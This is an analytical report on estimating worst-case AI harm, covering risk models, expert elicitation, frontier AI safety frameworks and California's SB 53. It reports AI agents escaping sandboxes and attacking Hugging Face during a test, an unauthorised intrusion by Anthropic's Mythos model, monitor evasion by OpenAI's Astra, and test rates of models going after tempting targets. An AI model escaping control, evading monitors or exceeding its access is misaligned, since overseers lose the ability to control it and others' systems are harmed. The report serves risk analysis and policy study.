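Missing branches are a particular worry with AI. Traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is a poor fit for general-purpose models working in open-ended settings. They also find no consensus on how best to model AI risk.

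*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, is one attempt to adapt the method. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from a few well-known disasters. They consider harm from the system's competence as well as its incompetence. They then trace how each feature could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Finally, they assign risk levels in broad bands and write down their assumptions.

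This approach deliberately favours breadth over precision, which suits a search for the worst case. It also draws on evidence and threat analysis, not just past failure rates. But an assessor still has to put each hazard in a band, and could do so by comparing it with familiar incidents.

### How an incident can distort a model

Modelers can also use incident data for the wrong quantity. Srivastava and Sah do this when they apply their expected-loss formula to Knight Capital. They treat the firm's actual $440 million loss as the expected loss, set the probability of harm at 0.9 and the maximum loss at $500 million, and calculate that the software deployment had a 98% chance of failing.

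That calculation treats one disastrous day as the average result of a deployment. Knight had presumably updated its software many times without losing $440 million. If one deployment in 1,000 failed this badly, the expected loss per deployment would be $440,000. Srivastava and Sah estimate that better testing would have reduced the expected loss to $45 million, but that is a 90% saving only if the 98% is right.

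The error makes failures look far too common, so it would lead Knight to expect too many disasters. The firm's worst-case estimate would stay at $500 million, because that maximum does not depend on how often the software fails.

### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

The research organisation SaferAI has made the most detailed published attempt to put numbers on AI misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

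Each model calculates an expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues break the attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. They calculate this loss for attackers with no useful AI, for attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and for attackers whose AI can do every task in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

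Expected losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine models. They were lower in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the researchers used language models in place of experts. The language models' estimates had narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original data, and these ranges left out some of the largest losses and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues present all the results as illustrations and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

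These models estimate future harm, but their baseline figures for attacks without AI come from historical rates and case studies, reviewed by experts. Even these figures are uncertain, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

Murray and colleagues also used the record to choose which attacks to model, favouring kinds that had been common and dropping those they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. That makes sense for estimating typical losses over the next year or two. But a planner estimating the worst case is also concerned with new kinds of attack, such as a hobbyist using AI to shut down a power station, and none of the nine models includes that possibility.

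The models also estimate average annual losses, which are different from the worst single loss. For the damage from a successful attack, Murray and colleagues use what statisticians call a PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its average is

(a + 4m + b)/6.

With a minimum of $0.1 million, a most likely value of $1 million and a maximum of $10 million, the average is $2.35 million. Raising the maximum to $100 million raises the average to $17.35 million. The maximum therefore strongly affects the result, although it is probably the number experts know least about. The model also excludes any loss above the maximum, whereas real cyber losses have a very heavy tail. Because the maximum sets the severity ceiling in these models, a planner should first check what it was based on.

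### Asking experts for the missing numbers

No record shows how much an AI that can solve a certain hacking problem would increase ransomware losses, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate it, using a procedure designed to reduce common errors of judgement. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached agreed to take part. The study focused on ransomware attacks against small companies.

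For every quantity in the model, the experts gave their best guess, the lowest and highest values they found plausible, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They did this separately for five levels of AI ability, so each expert gave 50 sets of answers. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters and answered again. This took so long that Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five different experts for the other eight kinds of attack.

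Human experts and a language model both gave estimates for the ransomware model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Combined, these differences could make the experts' estimate of AI's effect on total losses more than ten times as large as the language model's. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth, but if the experts' were, the results for the other eight kinds of attack are probably too low.

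The human experts also became less certain as the AI in the question became more capable, and their estimates of total losses had heavier tails. Careful estimates should widen in this way as they move further from experience. The language model's uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

Asking experts for estimates does not remove the risk of anchoring and may even introduce it. The experts apparently had the figure for attacks without AI in front of them, since Murray and colleagues report with surprise that one person seemed to ignore it and gave an estimate one-third as large. This resembles a laboratory anchoring experiment, although the figure here is informative and should have some influence. Researchers could measure that influence by asking half the experts for their estimates before showing them the figure.

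Knowing which experts to trust is also hard. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's should usually be less certain of it. Among the nine experts, the correlation between distance from the group's average and the width of the plausible range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts adjusted their confidence and others hardly did. In other studies, experts overestimated how much AI would help novices in a biology laboratory and underestimated its progress on mathematics tests, so no single correction applies. A partial remedy, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, is to include questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who do well on them.

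### Losses that insurers have never paid

Insurers have long used scenarios for disasters that do not appear in their claims records. The largest solar storm on record struck in 1859, before there were power grids to damage. The Lloyd's report cites an earlier estimate that a storm of that size would now leave 20 to 40 million Americans without electricity for 16 days to two years, at a cost of $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion. The length of the outage would depend partly on the supply of spare transformers.

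A comparable storm left the sun in July 2012 but missed the Earth, so it would not appear in insurance claims. The region it came from had faced the Earth nine days earlier. Since that part of the sun takes about 25 days to rotate, the estimated chance of a hit that month was about 4%.

An AI scenario could work in a similar way. Suppose 5,000 of an insurer's customers depend on one company's model, and a faulty update makes it unusable or unsafe for several days. If 40% of them have to stop work and each of those loses $2 million, the total is $4 billion. The insurer can get the 5,000 from its own files, without any history of AI incidents. The 40% is harder to estimate, but the insurer could ask customers how long they could manage without the model.

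The insurer's payments would stop at the policy limits, so it could reasonably use a ceiling below $4 billion. A government could not, because it would also have to deal with the uninsured losses.

### Detailed stories and forgotten branches

A common objection to scenarios is that a detailed story seems more likely than it is. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment in which some people estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second disaster can't be more probable, because it is one way for the first to happen, but the second group gave higher estimates. An analyst who has spent weeks on a scenario about AI and a power grid might well overestimate its probability in the same way.

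Event trees partly guard against this. Each added step multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so a scenario with seven steps, each with a 50% chance given the steps before it, has less than a 1% chance of happening in full. An analyst can also ask for the probability of the broad outcome first, then check that no detailed version of it is given a higher probability.

But multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make the estimate too low. Suppose a step has a true probability of 50%, and an analyst splits it into three smaller steps. If the analyst gives each one 50% because each feels uncertain, the estimate falls to 12.5%, although the danger hasn't changed. A low probability for one scenario also doesn't mean the total risk is low. If ten independent routes lead to the same disaster, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is nearly 10%.

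People can also underestimate the causes that a fault tree leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. When the researchers removed several major branches, people should have moved those probabilities to the category for all other problems, but they moved much too little. Experienced mechanics did no better.

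For worst-case planning, omitting a scenario from the tree is usually a worse error than exaggerating the probability of a listed one. Exaggeration may waste money, but planners may not prepare at all for a scenario that is missing.

### What the nuclear record added

For decades, engineers have used event trees to estimate the risk of nuclear power accidents, so their scenarios can be compared with a long record of experience. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) cites several statistical studies of past accidents, almost all of which found that the engineers' models greatly underestimated the risk.

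Wheatley and colleagues analysed 174 accidents at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014, each of which killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They estimated that accidents costing more than $20 million now happen at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or about one a year worldwide. The distribution of damage had an extremely heavy tail, with a shape parameter ξ of about 1.8, and Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the damage in the database. Using their model, they estimated an even chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years.

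Specialists in the engineers' method reply that the comparison is unfair because most plant models cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant, and so were never estimates of the total risk. If so, the models may have been correct within that scope. But anyone who used the results as the total risk of an accident would still have been badly misled, because the models left out whole classes of accidents.

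Another objection is that the nuclear industry learns from accidents, so old ones are a poor guide to today's plants. The data partly support this. Among accidents costing more than $20 million, the median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, though better reporting of smaller accidents may explain some of the fall. But the tail became heavier over the same period. Safety improvements after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 may have prevented many ordinary accidents but done little about the worst ones.

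The largest accidents may not fit even this heavy tail. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that they form a separate group, probably because a radiation release above a certain level can run out of control. If so, a planner would need a physical explanation of how that happens as well as the statistics.

The nuclear comparison shows that scenarios can give lower estimates than records, so planners who discard the record can underestimate the worst case. Relying on a narrow record can also lead to underestimates, as when Fukushima's designers took their tsunami height from a record at a nearby port. The accident database was more useful because it covered many kinds of failure at hundreds of plants over several decades, but no comparable record exists for a new AI capability.

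### Combining a scenario with a clean record

A planner may worry about a scenario that has never occurred in the incident record. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, can be used to work out how much weight the scenario and the record should each get. Jackson and colleagues note that analysts can use it to revise a risk model with results from benchmarks and red-teaming as well as incidents.

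The event tree for water utilities gave a central estimate of 0.1 outages a year and extremes of 0.004 and 2.7. Suppose an analyst gives the central estimate a 50% chance of being right and each extreme 25%. If the true rate is λ outages a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). After t years without an outage, the analyst multiplies each rate's starting probability by e^(−λt) for that rate, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

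| Outages a year | Starting probability | After one clean month | After one clean year | After five clean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 25% | 26% | 35% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52% | 63% | 55% |
| 2.7 | 25% | 21% | 2% | Almost 0 |
| Average rate | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

One year without an outage nearly rules out the highest estimated rate, but even five such years barely help distinguish the other two. After five years, the average rate is still about one outage every 18 years, so a planner who prepares for anything expected more than once a century should keep preparing for this outage. The lack of outages also doesn't change the $2 billion loss at the end of the tree's worst branch.

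The clean period starts only when attackers get the capability. If they got it last month, the results in the second column won't apply for a long time, even if the incident database goes back ten years. And if the database would record only half of such outages, five clean years count as two and a half.

Failed attacks can also change the estimate. Suppose utilities' logs from the clean year show that attackers got into the office network in 40 of 100 attempts, rather than the 10 in 100 used in the tree. If the other probabilities stay the same, the central estimate rises from 0.1 outages a year to 0.4, even though the incident database is still empty.

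## How AI companies set their thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish policies that describe disasters they want to prevent and use tests to judge when a model could help cause one. A company can therefore imagine a very large disaster and still react too late, because past tests suggested that its models were far from being able to help cause it.

### How much harm the companies have in mind

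OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most specific figures. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $200 billion would be more than 30 times the Binance theft, and it is debatable whether the theft was an AI incident.

The dollar figure is older than most of the incident record. It appeared in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which described the human toll less precisely, as death or severe harm for "many individuals". The only reason OpenAI gives for the 2025 figures is that a high bar should ensure the gravest risks get enough attention.

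These figures are the minimum harm that OpenAI counts as severe, so its scenarios are a better guide to the worst harm it considers. In the worst biological scenario in the 2025 framework, a new disease agent could kill millions of people, roughly a thousand times the harm threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February, sets no numerical threshold for catastrophic risks. It describes them as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deals separately with laws that define these risks numerically.

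*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's safety policy, which is organised around "critical capability levels". A model at one of these levels could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions.

None of the three companies appears to have taken its harm threshold from a database of AI incidents. If recorded incidents are lowering the companies' estimates of worst-case harm, they must be doing so by influencing which capabilities the companies watch for or how they judge whether a model has them.

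### Where the capability thresholds came from

OpenAI chose its original categories in 2023 by looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would have to come before any catastrophe its staff "could reasonably envision". It called the levels within each category speculative. Google DeepMind described a similar method for its 2024 framework. Its researchers looked for ways a model could cause severe harm, then worked out the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to that harm.

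In its 2025 framework, OpenAI distinguishes new kinds of danger from existing ones. A model has High capability if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical capability if it creates a risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI adds in a footnote that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may need safeguards against harms that have never happened. The policy therefore addresses the central objection to relying on incident records, which is that they cover only past harms.

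The table shows what seems to lie behind the main thresholds. The Anthropic rows use the February 2026 wording.

| Threshold | What the model could do | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Help someone with basic training create a known threat | Known weapons becoming available to more people |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological one without human help | A scenario with millions of deaths |
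| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | Existing kinds of attack in much larger numbers |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invent and carry out new attacks | A scenario in which one attacker hacks military or industrial systems |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Outdo human research scientists, or speed up progress fivefold from its 2024 rate for several months | A scenario in which oversight can't keep up |
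| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | A misuse scenario |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | A scenario measured against a past pandemic |
| Anthropic, sabotage | Use its access to make a later global catastrophe much more likely | A scenario, at first inside AI companies |
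| Anthropic, automated research | Fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | A scenario measured against past progress |

These thresholds do refer to the past, but mostly as a point of comparison. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares a weapon's damage with a pandemic. Some of the numbers have no stated justification. For example, OpenAI doesn't explain why a fivefold speed-up is Critical and a threefold one isn't.

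A threshold based on a past disaster can still exclude serious risks. Under Anthropic's February wording, a model that could help experts make a new weapon as deadly as COVID-19, but no deadlier, would not have crossed the threshold for novel weapons. This comparison pushes the threshold up, whereas the usual worry is that anchoring pushes estimates down, but a higher threshold could also delay precautions. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern".

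OpenAI has also changed its wording. In 2023, a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any model could ever have done. The 2025 version requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model can qualify more easily and the strictest safeguards apply earlier. The alternative condition, inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack, stayed the same.

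### How the companies decide that a model has crossed one

OpenAI begins with automated tests and sets warning scores for them in advance. If the results are unclear, its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, can ask experts for closer study. The group recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide.

For these tests, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, along with the best software tools it has. It still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may get out of the model later. OpenAI therefore accepts that red-team findings can understate what a model can do, but it doesn't specify how much it adds to allow for this.

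Anthropic has moved away from setting the tests in advance. In its February policy, the company concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This leaves room for new kinds of evidence, but makes the outcome depend more on who is judging the argument.

Anthropic had faced this problem before. Earlier in February, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

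Companies also commit to less than they once did when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The February policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the industry, because a company that paused alone might leave AI development to less careful rivals. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. Safeguards may therefore be too weak for the disaster a company has imagined, for reasons unrelated to anchoring.

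*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted when the 2025 version came out, described the new framework's structure as more sensible than the old one's and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how sure the company had to be that a safeguard worked, and argued that without this the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

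### How Astra became OpenAI's first Critical model

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to several days of internal tests and expert assessments. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. Astra had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

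"Cannot rule out" is a useful threshold for acting on a dangerous capability. OpenAI began tightening its controls on its Astra model while the evidence was still incomplete. It moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

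OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the stronger evidence the company then collected. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The perfect score left the upper limit of the model's ability unknown, and the model may have seen the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

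The expert-led tests came closest to the wording of the threshold. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that, when the browser opened a file, escaped its protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also found several flaws in a well-defended operating system and used them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

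On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The published examples cover one browser, one operating system and V8, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so concluding that Astra met it required judgement. That judgement was fairly safe, since few ordinary programs are harder to break into than a modern browser.

The important evidence for the thresholds came from successful laboratory attacks, which showed what the model could do before it had harmed anyone. No incident in a public database decided where the thresholds were set.

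### The safeguards that followed

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but did not do so in time. Instead, it set out its new requirements in a series of announcements while some work on Astra continued.

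OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI can argue that it had specified the safeguards by the time it was sure Astra was Critical. A stricter reader would reply that the framework promised a standard in advance, and that a company under pressure to release a product will be tempted to write a standard it can meet.

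OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse more attempts to get forbidden help with hacking. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker who made 20 independent attempts at those odds would still have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other defences, such as software that screens conversations and staff who investigate suspicious accounts.

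OpenAI also tested whether Astra would behave as its agents had in July. It ran the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack in a simulated environment, with tempting targets nearby. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. By the rule of three, zero attempts in 100 such tests would still be consistent with a rate of up to 3%.

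OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Better behaviour probably explains much of that drop, but a model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did, and the model can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to.

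### Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

Anthropic's verdict is harder to support than OpenAI's verdict on Astra. Testers can let a model attack a real browser on a computer they own, and one working attack proves that the model can do it. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps people make and release a new disease, so biology testers have to rely on written questions, partial laboratory tasks and expert opinion. They then have to judge how far that evidence is from showing that a model could help someone make a weapon.

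Step changes are a worry because they could reduce how much warning the tests give. Suppose a company scores its models from 0 to 100, expects serious danger at 80 and sets an alarm at 50. If each new model gains ten points, the alarm goes off three models before the danger. But if one model scores 45 and its successor scores 85, the company gets no warning from the earlier model, even though it tested both accurately.

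Anthropic once tried to build in such a margin. Its original policy included a "6x scaling buffer", meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before a scaled-up model could become dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques and had relied on past observations and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but added that it might later need better predictions. This estimate does rest directly on past experience, and Mowshowitz's doubt applies to its assumption of smooth improvement.

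Anthropic also tests each new model before releasing it. If those tests are good, it could detect a sudden jump past the threshold and hold the model back. That would protect against customers who want weapons, but it would do less to prevent theft of the model or misbehaviour inside the company, which can happen before the tests are finished. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

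If Anthropic had reached the other verdict, the February policy would have required less change than a reader might expect from the word "threshold". The company planned to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers about them. For the industry as a whole, it recommended protections strong enough to stop even well-resourced groups from stealing a model or reliably getting around its safeguards. Anthropic clearly had a very large disaster in mind, but it committed to less than it recommended for the industry.

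### Learning from Hugging Face

OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, on the same day it described its pauses in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company insisted that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. Astra's test results were another reason for them.

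OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026. When it assessed Astra in September, it used the Critical threshold from April 2025. So far, it has changed its safeguards in response to the attack but has announced no change to its definition of severe harm, which sets the size of the disaster it is trying to prevent.

OpenAI described a danger very similar to the attack in its 2025 framework, 15 months before the attack happened, so it did not need an incident to think of the scenario. It warned that a model with High cyber capability that could act for long periods without human direction might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring. It also called for safeguards against misaligned models when it used such a model internally on a large scale.

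*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is the closest case in the three companies' records to the error that critics of incident data fear, in which a low estimate leads to weak precautions.

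It isn't clear that anchoring caused the error. Staff may have expected the model to behave like earlier ones, which had done little harm, but the precautions may instead have been too weak because monitoring was expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors, and the company had concentrated its earlier monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The framework also focused on models that OpenAI was preparing to deploy, so a research model in the middle of a test could easily get less attention.

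A company that changes its rules after an accident has usually learned something, but it becomes anchored if it prepares only for a repeat of that accident. One test is whether the new precautions would also help against an event that was faster, larger or of a different kind.

OpenAI now isolates risky work so that one compromised program should not be enough to reach the internet. That would limit many kinds of escape, including ones that nobody has thought of. OpenAI also wants evidence of good behaviour throughout training, instead of mainly before release.

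Other measures resemble the July attack more closely, including the test with tempting targets, which copies its circumstances. In research, OpenAI's monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the work. An hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the July attack, which lasted for days, but an agent that needed only ten minutes could finish before anyone stopped it.

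OpenAI also acted late. Anthropic had disclosed an unauthorised intrusion by its Mythos model in April, and some of OpenAI's own staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. A company that learned well from hazards would have extended its monitoring then, but OpenAI did so only after its agents had broken into another company's servers. This looks more like a habit of waiting for harm before adding protection than an inability to imagine harm.

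OpenAI's 2023 framework made its preparedness team responsible for forecasting risks as well as testing for them. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Risks outside the tracked categories

OpenAI tracks a capability, and sets thresholds for it, only if the risk meets five conditions. The harm must be plausible, severe, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and AI must make possible something that wasn't possible with earlier tools. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents these conditions as a way to concentrate on the risks that most need advance preparation.

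Requiring risks to be measurable could exclude the least familiar ones. Researchers usually need some experience of a capability before they can build a good test for it. OpenAI partly addresses this by studying some risks as "Research Categories", without setting High and Critical thresholds for them. One of these categories is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI was still trying to understand that threat when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

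In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its tracked list to its research list. It said that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it could not study the danger fully on its own, and that building a bomb also requires material that is very hard to get. Those reasons may justify leaving the testing to governments, but the change means OpenAI has no published capability threshold for one of the few technologies that have killed tens of thousands of people in a day.

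OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in 2025. In 2023, it had set a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and had called such a model a powerful weapon for controlling countries. The company later decided that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It kept separate rules against political manipulation and continued to investigate misuse. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) led with the change.

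Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society could not be expected to cope with a model at the old Critical level, even with advance notice. He also argued that a company should track dangers long before they become problems, since that is the purpose of preparing. OpenAI's answer is reasonable for ordinary propaganda, which spreads slowly and which others can counter, but much weaker for a model that could win over generals or election officials one at a time.

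Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in the same year that OpenAI dropped persuasion. OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back into its rules in May 2026, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). That framework also covers loss of control.

OpenAI's first framework also included a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophe not yet listed. The 2025 version relies instead on periodic reviews of the categories and on significant new information. The difference could matter for a discovery like the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes a model that exploits flaws in many computer systems or carries out new kinds of attack. A model that found a mathematical flaw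 in a widely used cryptographic method but attacked nothing might not clearly meet either condition.

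## How laws set harm thresholds and reporting triggers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their own safety policies, but lawmakers have also started to set harm thresholds and reporting triggers. The reporting triggers may affect worst-case estimates more than the thresholds in the long run, because they determine which incidents enter the official record.

### How California defines catastrophic risk

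California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

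- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property loss. It also excludes harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

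These conditions can matter more than the numbers. The Binance theft was more than six times the dollar threshold, but humans planned it and used a fake job interview, so it would be hard to call it a cyberattack conducted without meaningful human oversight. A draft from July 2025 also covered models that "assist in a cyberattack", wording that would have fitted the theft better.

The same draft counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. If an AI agent stole $200,000 from each of 10,000 companies, the state could have treated the thefts as one $2 billion scheme under the draft. Under the final law, the developer could argue that no single incident came near $1 billion.

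### Where the figures came from

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill the year before, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 set its threshold at "mass casualties", without giving a number, or at least $500 million in damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, gives the new bill's thresholds as more than 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The casualty figure had fallen to 50 by the committee's analysis of 11 September.

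The September analysis explains why the bill covers these kinds of harm. A working group that Newsom convened after the veto had advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. The committee argued that the listed acts, including making such weapons and mounting large cyberattacks, used to require expert knowledge. This argument supports the list of acts but doesn't justify a threshold of 50 people or any other number.

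The committee's list of the main changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents does not include the lower casualty figure, which makes sense because lowering it brought more events within the law. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the summary for the final Senate vote, simply gives the two figures as the definition of catastrophic risk.

Nothing in this history suggests that lawmakers took their figures from an incident database. The evidence the committee cited for the gravest risks came mostly from demonstrations. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In another study, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours. The OECD's terms class these as hazards, so the lawmakers were already considering more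 than recorded harm.

In his veto message, Newsom asked for more evidence. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a law "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". SB 53 is partly an attempt to collect that evidence by making companies report what goes wrong. How much it collects depends on how the law defines a reportable event.

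### Four kinds of reportable incident

A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and lawmakers narrowed three of the definitions between July and September 2025.

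| What happens | July 2025 draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | More than 100 people, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property rights | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
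| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always reportable | Reportable only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

If a spy agency stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the signed law would not require the developer to report it until someone was hurt. This is odd because, according to the law's own findings, timely reporting is essential for alerting officials to "ongoing and emerging risks".

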